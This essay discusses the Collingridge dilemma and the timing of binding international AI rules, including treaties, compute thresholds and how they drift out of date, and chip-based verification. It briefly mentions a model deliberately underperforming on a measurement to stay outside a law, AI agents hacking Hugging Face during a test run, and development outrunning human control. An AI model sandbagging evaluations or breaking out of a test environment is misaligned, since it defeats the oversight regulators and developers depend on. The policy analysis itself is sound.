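# Premature global AI rules, lock-in and the Collingridge dilemma

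## The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem about when to control a new technology. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm shows, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, who worked at Aston University in Birmingham, England, set out the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

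The dilemma now comes up often in arguments about artificial intelligence, especially about whether governments should agree binding international rules soon or wait until they know more. Simon Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, writes that regulators who act too fast hold back useful work or drive it to more permissive countries, as he thinks the United States did with stem-cell research in 2001. Acting too slowly leaves people exposed to harm, and his example is two decades of inaction on social media. He describes international responses to AI so far as "overwhelmingly non-binding", so most of this choice is still open.

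### The argument, and the motor car in 1908

Collingridge started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's unwanted effects. The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) quotes them from the book in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Somebody must know about the harm, whether it has already begun or still lies ahead, and people must still be able to change the technology enough to prevent it. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on there is an information problem, because people can change the technology but don't know which change to make. Later there is a power problem, because they know what they would like to change but can no longer easily do it. In Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

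Collingridge wrote that early on, people cannot know enough about a technology's harms to *warrant* controlling its development. He did not deny that they can guess at harms, but a guess is a weak ground for restricting an industry.

Collingridge's own illustration was the motor car. In 1908 a government could have altered the design and use of cars without much trouble, but it could not have predicted air pollution, lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources or the effects of cars on social life. The British record largely supports him. According to Chesterman's *When to Regulate AI*, a Royal Commission that examined the risks of motor cars in 1906 saw the dust they threw up as the chief one. Hansard (1908), the official record of the British Parliament, shows that the House of Lords debated the matter in July 1908. One speaker described the misery of roadside cottagers on Sunday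 afternoons and went through the commission's three possible cures: changing the structure of the car, treating the surface of the roads, or regulating speed. All three were feasible at that early stage, but they were meant to deal with dust. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and cutting them means dealing with all that people have since built around the car.

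Collingridge called this later condition entrenchment, meaning that a technology has become hard to change because investment, habits and interests have grown up around it. Croy attributes this partly to technologies coming to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Smith and van Zwanenberg of the STEPS Centre in Brighton, commenting on a British inquiry into nanomaterials, add infrastructure, institutional commitments and consumer habits as causes. They point out that all of this usually builds up well before anyone has a satisfactory understanding of the technology's effects.

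Forecasts can make the dilemma worse. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle in the energy sector. Planners fear an electricity shortage, so they assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more. The forecast then seems to have been right, and building more large stations seems prudent. Because the planners consider only the consequences of supplying too little, a smaller and more decentralised system looks riskier, even when it would be easier to correct.

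### Choosing decisions that are cheap to correct

Most people who cite the dilemma leave out Collingridge's answer to it. Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation cite him more often than they engage closely with his arguments.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that error is unavoidable and that nobody can ever fully justify a decision in advance. Standard decision theory deals with choice under risk, where people list the possible outcomes, give each a probability, and pick the option with the highest expected gain. Collingridge argued that with a new technology people choose under ignorance, and cannot even list all the possible outcomes. So they should ask what it will take to correct a decision if it turns out to be wrong. He called a decision corrigible when people can discover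 a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage and they can undo that damage at little expense.

This gives a way to compare options without predicting the future. The comparison covers the cost of monitoring, the cost of an error while it lasts, the time a correction takes, and the cost of applying the remedy (Collingridge's "control cost"). Where nobody can estimate the control cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if they fail. He also preferred many small units to a few very large ones. In *The Management of Scale* (1992) and the earlier book, he listed signs of an inflexible technology: a long lead time, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle. Small units give up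 economies of scale, and Collingridge said that flexibility is generally expensive.

Collingridge's advice therefore differs from "regulate early", although writers often cite the dilemma to support early regulation. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) presents the European Union's AI Act as an answer to the dilemma, because the act comes "early enough to prevent harm, yet flexibly enough to sustain innovation". The paper points to devices such as regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a system under official supervision before it goes on the market. On Collingridge's view, this argument depends almost entirely on the act being flexible, because an early rule that nobody can revise is no better than a power station programme that nobody can stop.

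### What the critics say

Croy objects to the remedy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, then nobody could estimate what it would cost to monitor that pollution, or what the error would cost while it lasted. Yet these quantities are supposed to show which path is the corrigible one. Flexibility also costs money, and how much of it to buy depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which may be trivial. When a problem is pressing, as in Croy's example of the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach can be just as reasonable.

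Collingridge's partial reply was that one can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. That seems right, since a single huge dam will be harder to undo than a hundred small pumps, whatever goes wrong. But it does not tell anyone how much extra to pay for the pumps, and Croy is right that deciding this requires some rough prediction. Croy concludes that most technologies lie between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late, and that a society that knows little should develop several alternatives and make sure that some of them are easy to correct.

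Experience since 1980 supports Collingridge on that middle ground. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats knowledge and control as two conditions that vary from case to case. A new technology can carry familiar risks. A new engine or factory, for example, still emits substances whose behaviour chemists understand, and regulators have dealt with many such risks, even if they usually started late. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed the dilemma most strongly, but the article counts it as a success of risk management because engineers built in several layers of protection and a small number of competent organisations run the plants. The hard cases include risks that work through newly discovered mechanisms, risks that depend on how people and governments respond, and "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose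 AI fits that last description well, so the fairly good record on air pollution offers only limited reassurance.

Ignorance may not be what stops people from acting early. Nobody could have foreseen the harm from leaded petrol in 1908, but by the 1920s somebody had. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how Yandell Henderson, a professor of physiology at Yale, warned a conference that lead was as serious a danger to public health as infectious disease, and that the harm would build up gradually. The United States still chose leaded petrol in 1925. The UCLA article reports a similar finding by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries. When nobody is sure how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, and overfishing follows. In cases like these, the information problem and the power problem occur together,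 because an industry with money at stake can exploit doubt from the start.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, object to the picture of technology behind the dilemma, which they find makes assumptions about time, knowledge and who holds power. In this picture, society stands outside an entrenched technology and can only watch it develop, or perhaps slow it down. That comes close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic whatever people want. They reply that researchers and funders make choices throughout a technology's development. Much modern research also has a stated purpose from the start, which people can debate before they know any consequences. Liebert and Schmidt also note that Collingridge was never very specific about what counts as "early" or "late".

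This objection applies more to the dilemma on its own than to Collingridge's wider view, since he probably would not have written a book of advice if he had thought technology could not be steered. When a critic accused him in the 1980s of separating technology from society, he answered that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. The objection still matters for AI because, as Chesterman notes, a small number of private companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. Entrenchment then results partly from the decisions of identifiable people, and a government can try to influence those decisions without knowing all their consequences.

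Genus and Stirling raise two further difficulties. Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say, but he gave no guidance on how to identify them or give them real influence. His preference for small steps is also hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which seem to need large, urgent ones.

### Two kinds of lock-in

Collingridge wrote about cars and power stations, but his argument also applies to rules. A rule on a new technology is a decision under ignorance. Regulators can choose almost any wording at the start, when they know least about which wording will work. Afterwards, companies spend money on complying, officials train to enforce the rule, and those who gain from it have a reason to defend it. The result is rule lock-in, in which a rule persists after people know it is wrong, because changing it is costly or somebody can block the change.

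Collingridge's own work provides another example involving lead. In the 1930s Kehoe was the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment, and his findings came to determine a threshold for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling retell the case as a warning about fields dominated by a few experts, because few other people can then find their mistakes. If a limit is too lenient, people who trust it will assume that any exposure below it is safe, so a mistaken rule can help entrench the technology it was supposed to control.

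Some rules go wrong even though no one made a mistake. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, which was harmless until engineers began to design ships without crews. Chesterman also mentions the American computer fraud statute of 1984. Read literally, it made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by jail.

A regulator therefore risks locking in either the technology or a poor rule. Acting early gives the technology less time to become entrenched but fixes the rule while knowledge is poor, whereas waiting improves the rule but gives the technology more time to become entrenched. Which danger is greater depends on how quickly the rule and the technology each become hard to change, and on how much harm a wrong or missing rule does in the meantime.

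Collingridge's marks of an inflexible technology suggest that a global treaty is an inflexible rule. It takes years to negotiate, a single text covers everybody, and checking compliance may need a specialised body with staff and money. Separate national laws are more like his small units, since one country can correct its own mistake without the others' agreement. But a national law can do little to control a developer in another country, which is the usual reason for wanting a treaty. Croy's point about pressing problems also applies, since a rigid rule may be worth its drawbacks if the danger is grave and close.

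### Treaties, protocols, annexes and declarations

How firmly an international rule locks in depends a good deal on the form governments give it. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it creates legal duties for those that join. A document called a convention, a covenant or an agreement can also be a treaty.

A protocol here means a further treaty that builds on an earlier one. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which contained general duties to protect the ozone layer, and in 1987 they added the Montreal Protocol, which set limits on chemicals. States have to join a protocol separately. The United States, for instance, is a party to the 1992 UN climate convention but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol. Governments can therefore agree on principles first and set numerical limits when they know more.

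An annex is a technical attachment to a treaty or protocol, such as a list of substances or a table of limits. It normally binds members just as the main text does, but they can often change it by an easier procedure. The 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, for example, lists species in annexes called appendices, which its members revise at their regular conferences.

Treaties, protocols and their annexes are binding, but a numerical limit can be hard to correct in the main text of a treaty and much easier to correct in an annex. A non-binding declaration, such as the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development of 1992, records principles or intentions and creates no legal duty by itself. Governments can replace it or quietly drop it, so it carries little risk of rule lock-in, though for the same reason it may do little to stop a technology from becoming entrenched.

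## International AI rules and the dispute over their timing

Nearly all agreements between governments on AI are non-binding. The main exception is a framework convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and requires the states that join to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), it has 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan, and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026.

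Signing the treaty does not bind a country to it. The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, which the EU is not. Eunews reported that the Council's secretary general hoped at the signing ceremony for quick ratifications, but the first took twenty months. In late October 2026 the Dutch government's status list still showed only that ratification, so the treaty cannot take effect before 2027.

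When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply it to private companies through its own AI Act. The act already binds companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU's 27 countries, and the EU can revise it on its own. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU has just revised the act to postpone its obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

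The voluntary agreements come largely from rival groups of countries. The United States leads Pax Silica, a declaration on supply chains for chips and rare earths with 24 signatories. In June 2026, it and 34 other nations also signed a statement favouring growth through AI. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories "express our desire to pursue" an approach that promotes entrepreneurship, wording that seems hard to breach. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials describe as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Members may take on some duties towards the organisation, but the officials' description includes no limits on what developers may build.

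The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a conference on AI, neither of which makes rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the UN (2026) expects the first full report in 2027. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva a few days after the preliminary report came out. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, the only further session in its current mandate.

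### Proposals for a binding agreement

Governments disagreed openly about binding rules at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) summarised the week for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test run that summer, the UN panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

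Trump's refusal matters more than most other leaders' would. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A treaty without the United States would not cover most of the activity it was meant to control.

Several campaigns want a treaty on AI. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, says governments should agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people back the call, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award. Governments entered December without such an agreement. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior figures, want the United States and China to start negotiating common safety standards. The Machine Intelligence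 Research Institute, a research group in California, has drafted an agreement. At a New York forum in September, ministers and UN officials called on states to open negotiations that November for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Other campaigners work through national law. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything. Aguirre also addresses his demands to individual countries. He wants each country to license AI developers, make company executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar unsafe companies from its market. Someone can therefore want fast action without wanting a treaty, and some arguments for speed support only national laws.

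### The case for waiting

Anton Leicht wrote *A Moving Target* just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He was glad the moratorium had failed but did not think anyone knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively. Legislators have to decide whether to regulate models, whole systems or companies, and whether to set rules in advance or hold developers responsible afterwards. Leicht thinks the right answers depend on technical details that nobody can forecast reliably. Tracking where computing power goes does not help much, since the same chips serve many different methods. Waiting for measurable effects on jobs or growth gives better evidence, but a sudden jump in ability could arrive before anyone has measured the effects of the last one.

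Leicht therefore faces the Collingridge dilemma and doesn't claim to resolve it. He supports transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers, but thinks they are too modest for the size of the problem. He also considers passing laws now that take effect only when AI reaches some measured level. He expects these to fail, because developers could train a model to do well on the measurement, or have it underperform on purpose to stay outside the law. Politicians would also get little credit for a law that has no effect for years.

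Leicht's forecast has held up better than his argument implied it would. In mid-2025 he expected AI to develop towards agents that work alone on long tasks. A year later the UN panel reported that the length of software tasks such agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months. So people could foresee the general direction, at least for a year. But choosing a legal threshold is harder than foreseeing the direction, so Leicht's point about detail still holds. It applies with more force to treaties, which are harder to correct than the national laws he had in mind.

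Lawmakers who don't yet understand a technology can also define it badly. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that the bill sponsored by Senator Sanders would forbid traits that its own sponsors say are present in AI already in use. If that is right, a ban meant for a future danger would also cover ordinary products. Congress could amend such a law within a session, but the same definition would be much more likely to become locked in if it were written into a treaty.

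Kevin Frazier (2024), a law professor, would put research first. His September paper, *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, proposes a cycle in which researchers study a technology's risks and turn the findings into recommendations, and governments then legislate and pay for more research. He warns that without continuing research, laws may become outdated or even change the technology for the worse. His model is car safety, where American insurers and regulators collect accident reports, design crash tests around them, and use the results to update the standards. For AI, he wants an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which would gather experts at fixed intervals to agree on what they know.

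The car example also shows the risk of waiting. Frazier writes that for decades people discovered the dangers of cars mostly through bad luck, and that insurers began testing only after the dangers had become obvious. By then the car was thoroughly entrenched, which is the problem Collingridge described. Frazier argues that research should start earlier next time, and with AI it has. The UN panel is close to what he asked for, although it doesn't make recommendations. But its first report gives little support for governments waiting until the research is finished. The panel concluded that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that the evidence may become clear only after the chance to use it has passed.

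Some critics accept regulation and object only to a single global structure for it. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, opens her 2023 article *The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation* by noting that everyone recognises an urgent need for governments to regulate AI. She calls only the international part premature. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, likewise call attempts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited". They were answering Guterres and the founders of OpenAI, who had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

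Kerry and colleagues argue that nobody can predict at which stage a risk will appear, because developers do not know everything a model can do when they release it and other people can then retrain it. In their view, many overlapping bodies can try different rules, and if one gets a rule wrong, the others can continue their work. Collingridge preferred many small units for a similar reason.

Kerry and colleagues' model is the internet, which loosely connected organisations run without a central authority. It is a fair example of governance that adapts, but they concede that engineers later had to retrofit security and privacy, and that the network also helped harmful information spread. These problems of entrenchment grew under the kind of governance that Kerry and colleagues recommend. Their argument also allows for several limited treaties, since their objection is to consolidation.

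In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) doubt that countries could define what a treaty requires or verify compliance. They cite research showing that people within most countries disagree about what an "aligned" AI model would be, and they expect even less agreement between countries. Nuclear treaties have a clear aim and deal with scarce, bulky materials, whereas inspectors checking an AI treaty would probably need to examine models, training data and company code. McBride and Thierer think rival states would refuse such inspections. Their main argument is that binding limits would make the United States lose its lead over China. That argument is about national advantage and does not depend on how much anyone knows about AI.

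The point about access has weakened a little since January 2025, when McBride and Thierer noted that companies had refused to give government safety institutes early access to their models. In May 2026 the American institute announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. But these are voluntary arrangements between companies and their own government, or a friendly one, so they are little evidence of whether the US would admit Chinese inspectors.

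### The case against waiting

People who want rules now mostly accept that knowledge of AI is poor, but they don't see this as a reason to wait. UN India's *AI explained* reports the UN panel's warning that the chance to establish effective global governance still exists but may not last long. Bengio adds that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. On this view, ignorance is a reason for restraint because some of the possible outcomes would be irreparable.

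Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Those who favor waiting usually argue that people learn from small accidents and correct the rules before a big one. That works for cars, because each crash is limited and leaves survivors and a wreck to examine. It fails if the first serious accident with a much more capable system also removes people's ability to correct it. Miotti mainly has to establish that an AI accident could do this, and recent incidents cannot settle the question because people have so far been able to respond to them.

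A prohibition also needs less technical knowledge than a graded system of tests and thresholds, because regulators do not have to decide how safe a system must be. But they still have to define what they are prohibiting. Schlangen objects to the Sanders bill on this point, and a treaty would need a better definition than a bill does.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, point out in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. The Elders add the repair of the ozone layer. These cases are good evidence that rival states can agree on binding limits, but weaker evidence about timing. States adopted the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, more than twenty years after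 Hiroshima, and concluded the full ban on chemical weapons in 1993, long after the gas attacks of the First World War. In both cases negotiators knew very well what the weapon did. The ozone agreements are the closest to early action, and in that case governments began with general duties and added limits later.

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, the international lawyers Harold Koh and Beatrice Walton (2026) argue that the AI industry's own warnings demand urgent legal work at the international level. One such warning came in July 2026, when more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, the signatories wrote that they "could be close to automating AI research", and that development might then outrun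 people's ability to understand or control it.

The signatories know the technology better than most regulators, and a company rarely gains by calling its own product dangerous. Some signatories may still hope for rules that hold back their competitors. Even sincere warnings are only a partial answer to Frazier, because they are evidence of danger but don't show which rule would reduce it. They are also relevant to how long governments can wait. If AI starts to do most AI research, both the technology and the knowledge needed to regulate it could change faster than diplomats can meet.

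The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) expresses the same fear and urges governments and developers to act "while the choice remains ours". It calls for sharing AI's benefits and for restraint in its most destabilising uses. States could agree on these aims before anyone had settled a threshold or a test, but the aims would be hard to enforce in that form.

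### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts that evidence could at least partly settle, such as how much a few more years of research would improve a rule. Leicht and Frazier expect important gains, while the UN panel expects the clearest evidence to arrive late. Both could be right, and the value of waiting would then depend on how much useful knowledge comes early.

People who call an international AI treaty premature tend to assume that its mistakes would last, while those who call it urgent tend to assume that governments could correct them. Neither group offers much evidence, although states have a long record of amending treaties that both could check.

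They also differ on how quickly AI will become hard to control, and on whether delay would make it harder for a government to act or leave it unable to act at all. Miotti's case depends on delay making action impossible, or nearly so. If delay only makes action harder, Leicht's caution looks much better.

Supporters of red lines think that by naming outcomes nobody should accept, negotiators can write a rule that outsiders can check and that stays sensible when the technology changes. McBride and Thierer think that governments would interpret the wording differently and that none would let inspectors in.

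## How compute thresholds and risk categories go out of date

Rule-writers can avoid part of this argument about wording by using a number. Engineers measure the arithmetic used to train an AI model in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step. A training compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a model falls under a rule. The EU's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, has one at 10²⁶. Several draft treaties would ban anyone from building models above a threshold.

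Compute thresholds are attractive mainly because regulators can apply them before a model exists to be tested. The developer has to plan the computation, reserve the chips and pay for them in advance. The amount of compute also gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that a model's error falls along a regular curve as developers increase its size, training data and training compute.

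A common estimate of training compute is C = 6ND. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. The 6 is the arithmetic for each parameter on each token: one multiplication and one addition to use the parameter, and about four more operations to work out how to adjust it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

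C = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold, and anyone who had the two planned figures could have worked it out before training began.

### Why a fixed number drifts

The relation between compute and danger changes over time. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers can afford a given number of FLOP, so a threshold that once covered only one or two exceptional models comes to cover ordinary products. Researchers also find better algorithms and data, which let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls this an increase in "software efficiency". As a result, models as able as those that first worried the rule-writers can fall below the threshold.

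Suppose governments sign a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because training a model with some dangerous ability takes that much compute. Published estimates of how much training efficiency improves each year range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold. After three years, training a model with the same ability would take 10²⁵ divided by 27, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, at the low estimate, and 10²⁵ divided by 216,000, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, at the high one.

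An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At half that speed, a thousand of them would reach the larger figure in about nine days, and one would reach the smaller figure in just over a day. The 60-fold gain is unlikely to continue for three years. But even at the slow rate, the treaty's number would be 27 times too high after three years, which is not long for a treaty. The Council of Europe's AI convention will need more than two years to go from signature to taking effect.

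Regulators have reason to raise a compute threshold as training runs grow and to lower it as efficiency improves, so no single revision can fix both problems.

### The European and Californian thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Very few models had passed that threshold when lawmakers agreed on it in December 2023. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 that had, and the total must be higher now.

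The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure it adopts on its own under a power the law gives it. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. Under the AI Act, the Commission must use this power when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary. This is about as easy as correcting a binding number gets, but the threshold has not changed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed it as 10²⁵ in September 2026, although lawmakers had by then amended other parts of the act. An easy procedure removes one cause of rule lock-in, but officials still have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold.

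In California the main problem is models that fall below the threshold. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the AI frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that the threshold alone could miss quite capable models. He also said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

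Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026, less than a year after the law passed, it has recommended a threshold a tenth as high, 10²⁵, for the models of large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes his advice easier to trust. He also acknowledged that publishing the figures had a competitive downside, and IT之家 notes that the leading companies usually keep their training compute secret. Officials trying to judge whether a threshold was out of date would therefore depend heavily on what companies chose to tell them.

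### Thresholds in draft treaties

The drafts differ widely on where a ban should begin. In 2025, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. At the other end of the range, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

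| Rule or draft | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, lower threshold | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues, upper threshold | 10²⁴ | Ban | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reporting to the government | Revoked |
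| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety and transparency duties | In force |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁷ | Ban | Proposal |

The compute thresholds in the two bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Efficiency gains would cover that gap in a little over six years at 3-fold a year, or in about 20 months at 60-fold a year. Negotiators who settle on a middle figure could be wrong by years in either direction.

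Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. They start with a low limit because they think one set too high could end in human extinction, whereas one set too low would deprive people of useful products. Under their limit, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴.

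Efficiency gains would weaken this limit too. If efficiency improved 3-fold a year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with 10²⁴ FLOP about 15 months after its release. If it improved 60-fold a year, that would take about four months. To counter this, the draft would restrict research on better training algorithms and let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues want only a few parties to have to approve such changes, so that they can be made quickly. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement, and other powerful states could join later.

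This would make the numbers far easier to correct than if every member had to ratify each new limit. It would also let two rivals decide for everybody, and if both had to consent, either could block a stricter limit that hurt its own companies. The thresholds also depend on the research restrictions, without which they would lose their meaning within a few years. Inspectors would check for forbidden research through methods such as interviews and whistleblowers, which would probably be harder than counting chips.

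The draft would verify compliance mainly by monitoring chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. The limit therefore makes sense with today's methods, but it too depends on an assumption about what developers can do with so little computation.

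If efficiency keeps improving, governments may have to lower a threshold so far to cover dangerous systems that they can no longer enforce it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying an international agreement and asked at what point each would stop working as violations require less computation. They expect tracking new chips and supervising known data centres to hold up fairly well, but finding hidden facilities is the weak point. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them.

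On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called McCandlish's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had spoken of "most" of the year's models, so the strongest could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He added that the damage to such agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. That seems fair, because a treaty only has to catch dangerous models, and nobody has yet shown that those need less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

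### Computation after training

A model also does arithmetic, called inference, every time somebody uses it. More inference often gives better answers, because the model can reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best one. Ansari reviewed the thresholds in the EU's act, the revoked American order and Britain's non-statutory code, and found that none attaches any duty to inference.

The amounts of compute involved are tiny compared with training. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A user who had it attempt a problem a hundred times, at 10,000 tokens an attempt, would use about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a fifty-millionth of what Meta used to train the model. None of this would count towards a training threshold, even if the hundredth attempt succeeded after the first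 had failed.

Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can sample repeatedly and reason at length. These figures are illustrative, but if they are roughly right, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could have this ability and still fall below every threshold in the table except the two in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. It would be right at the higher of those two. Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, or connecting a modest model to tools and a lasting memory so that it works as an agent.

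Rules could cover inference directly. Aguirre's proposal also limits how fast a running model may compute. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that commercial providers already run the basic technology for 15 of them. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, the case that matters most for a treaty. Many of the methods also depend on a commercial provider between the user and the model, so they are less effective when people run models on their own computers.

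### Perplexity as an alternative measure

A measure of what training has achieved would avoid the efficiency problem, because better algorithms would show up in the score. In November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one on behalf of OpenAI, where he is chief scientist. It applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

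log-perplexity = the average of −ln p over a test text

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, which is also called pretraining loss. A lower score means better prediction. A log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model's uncertainty is on average the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

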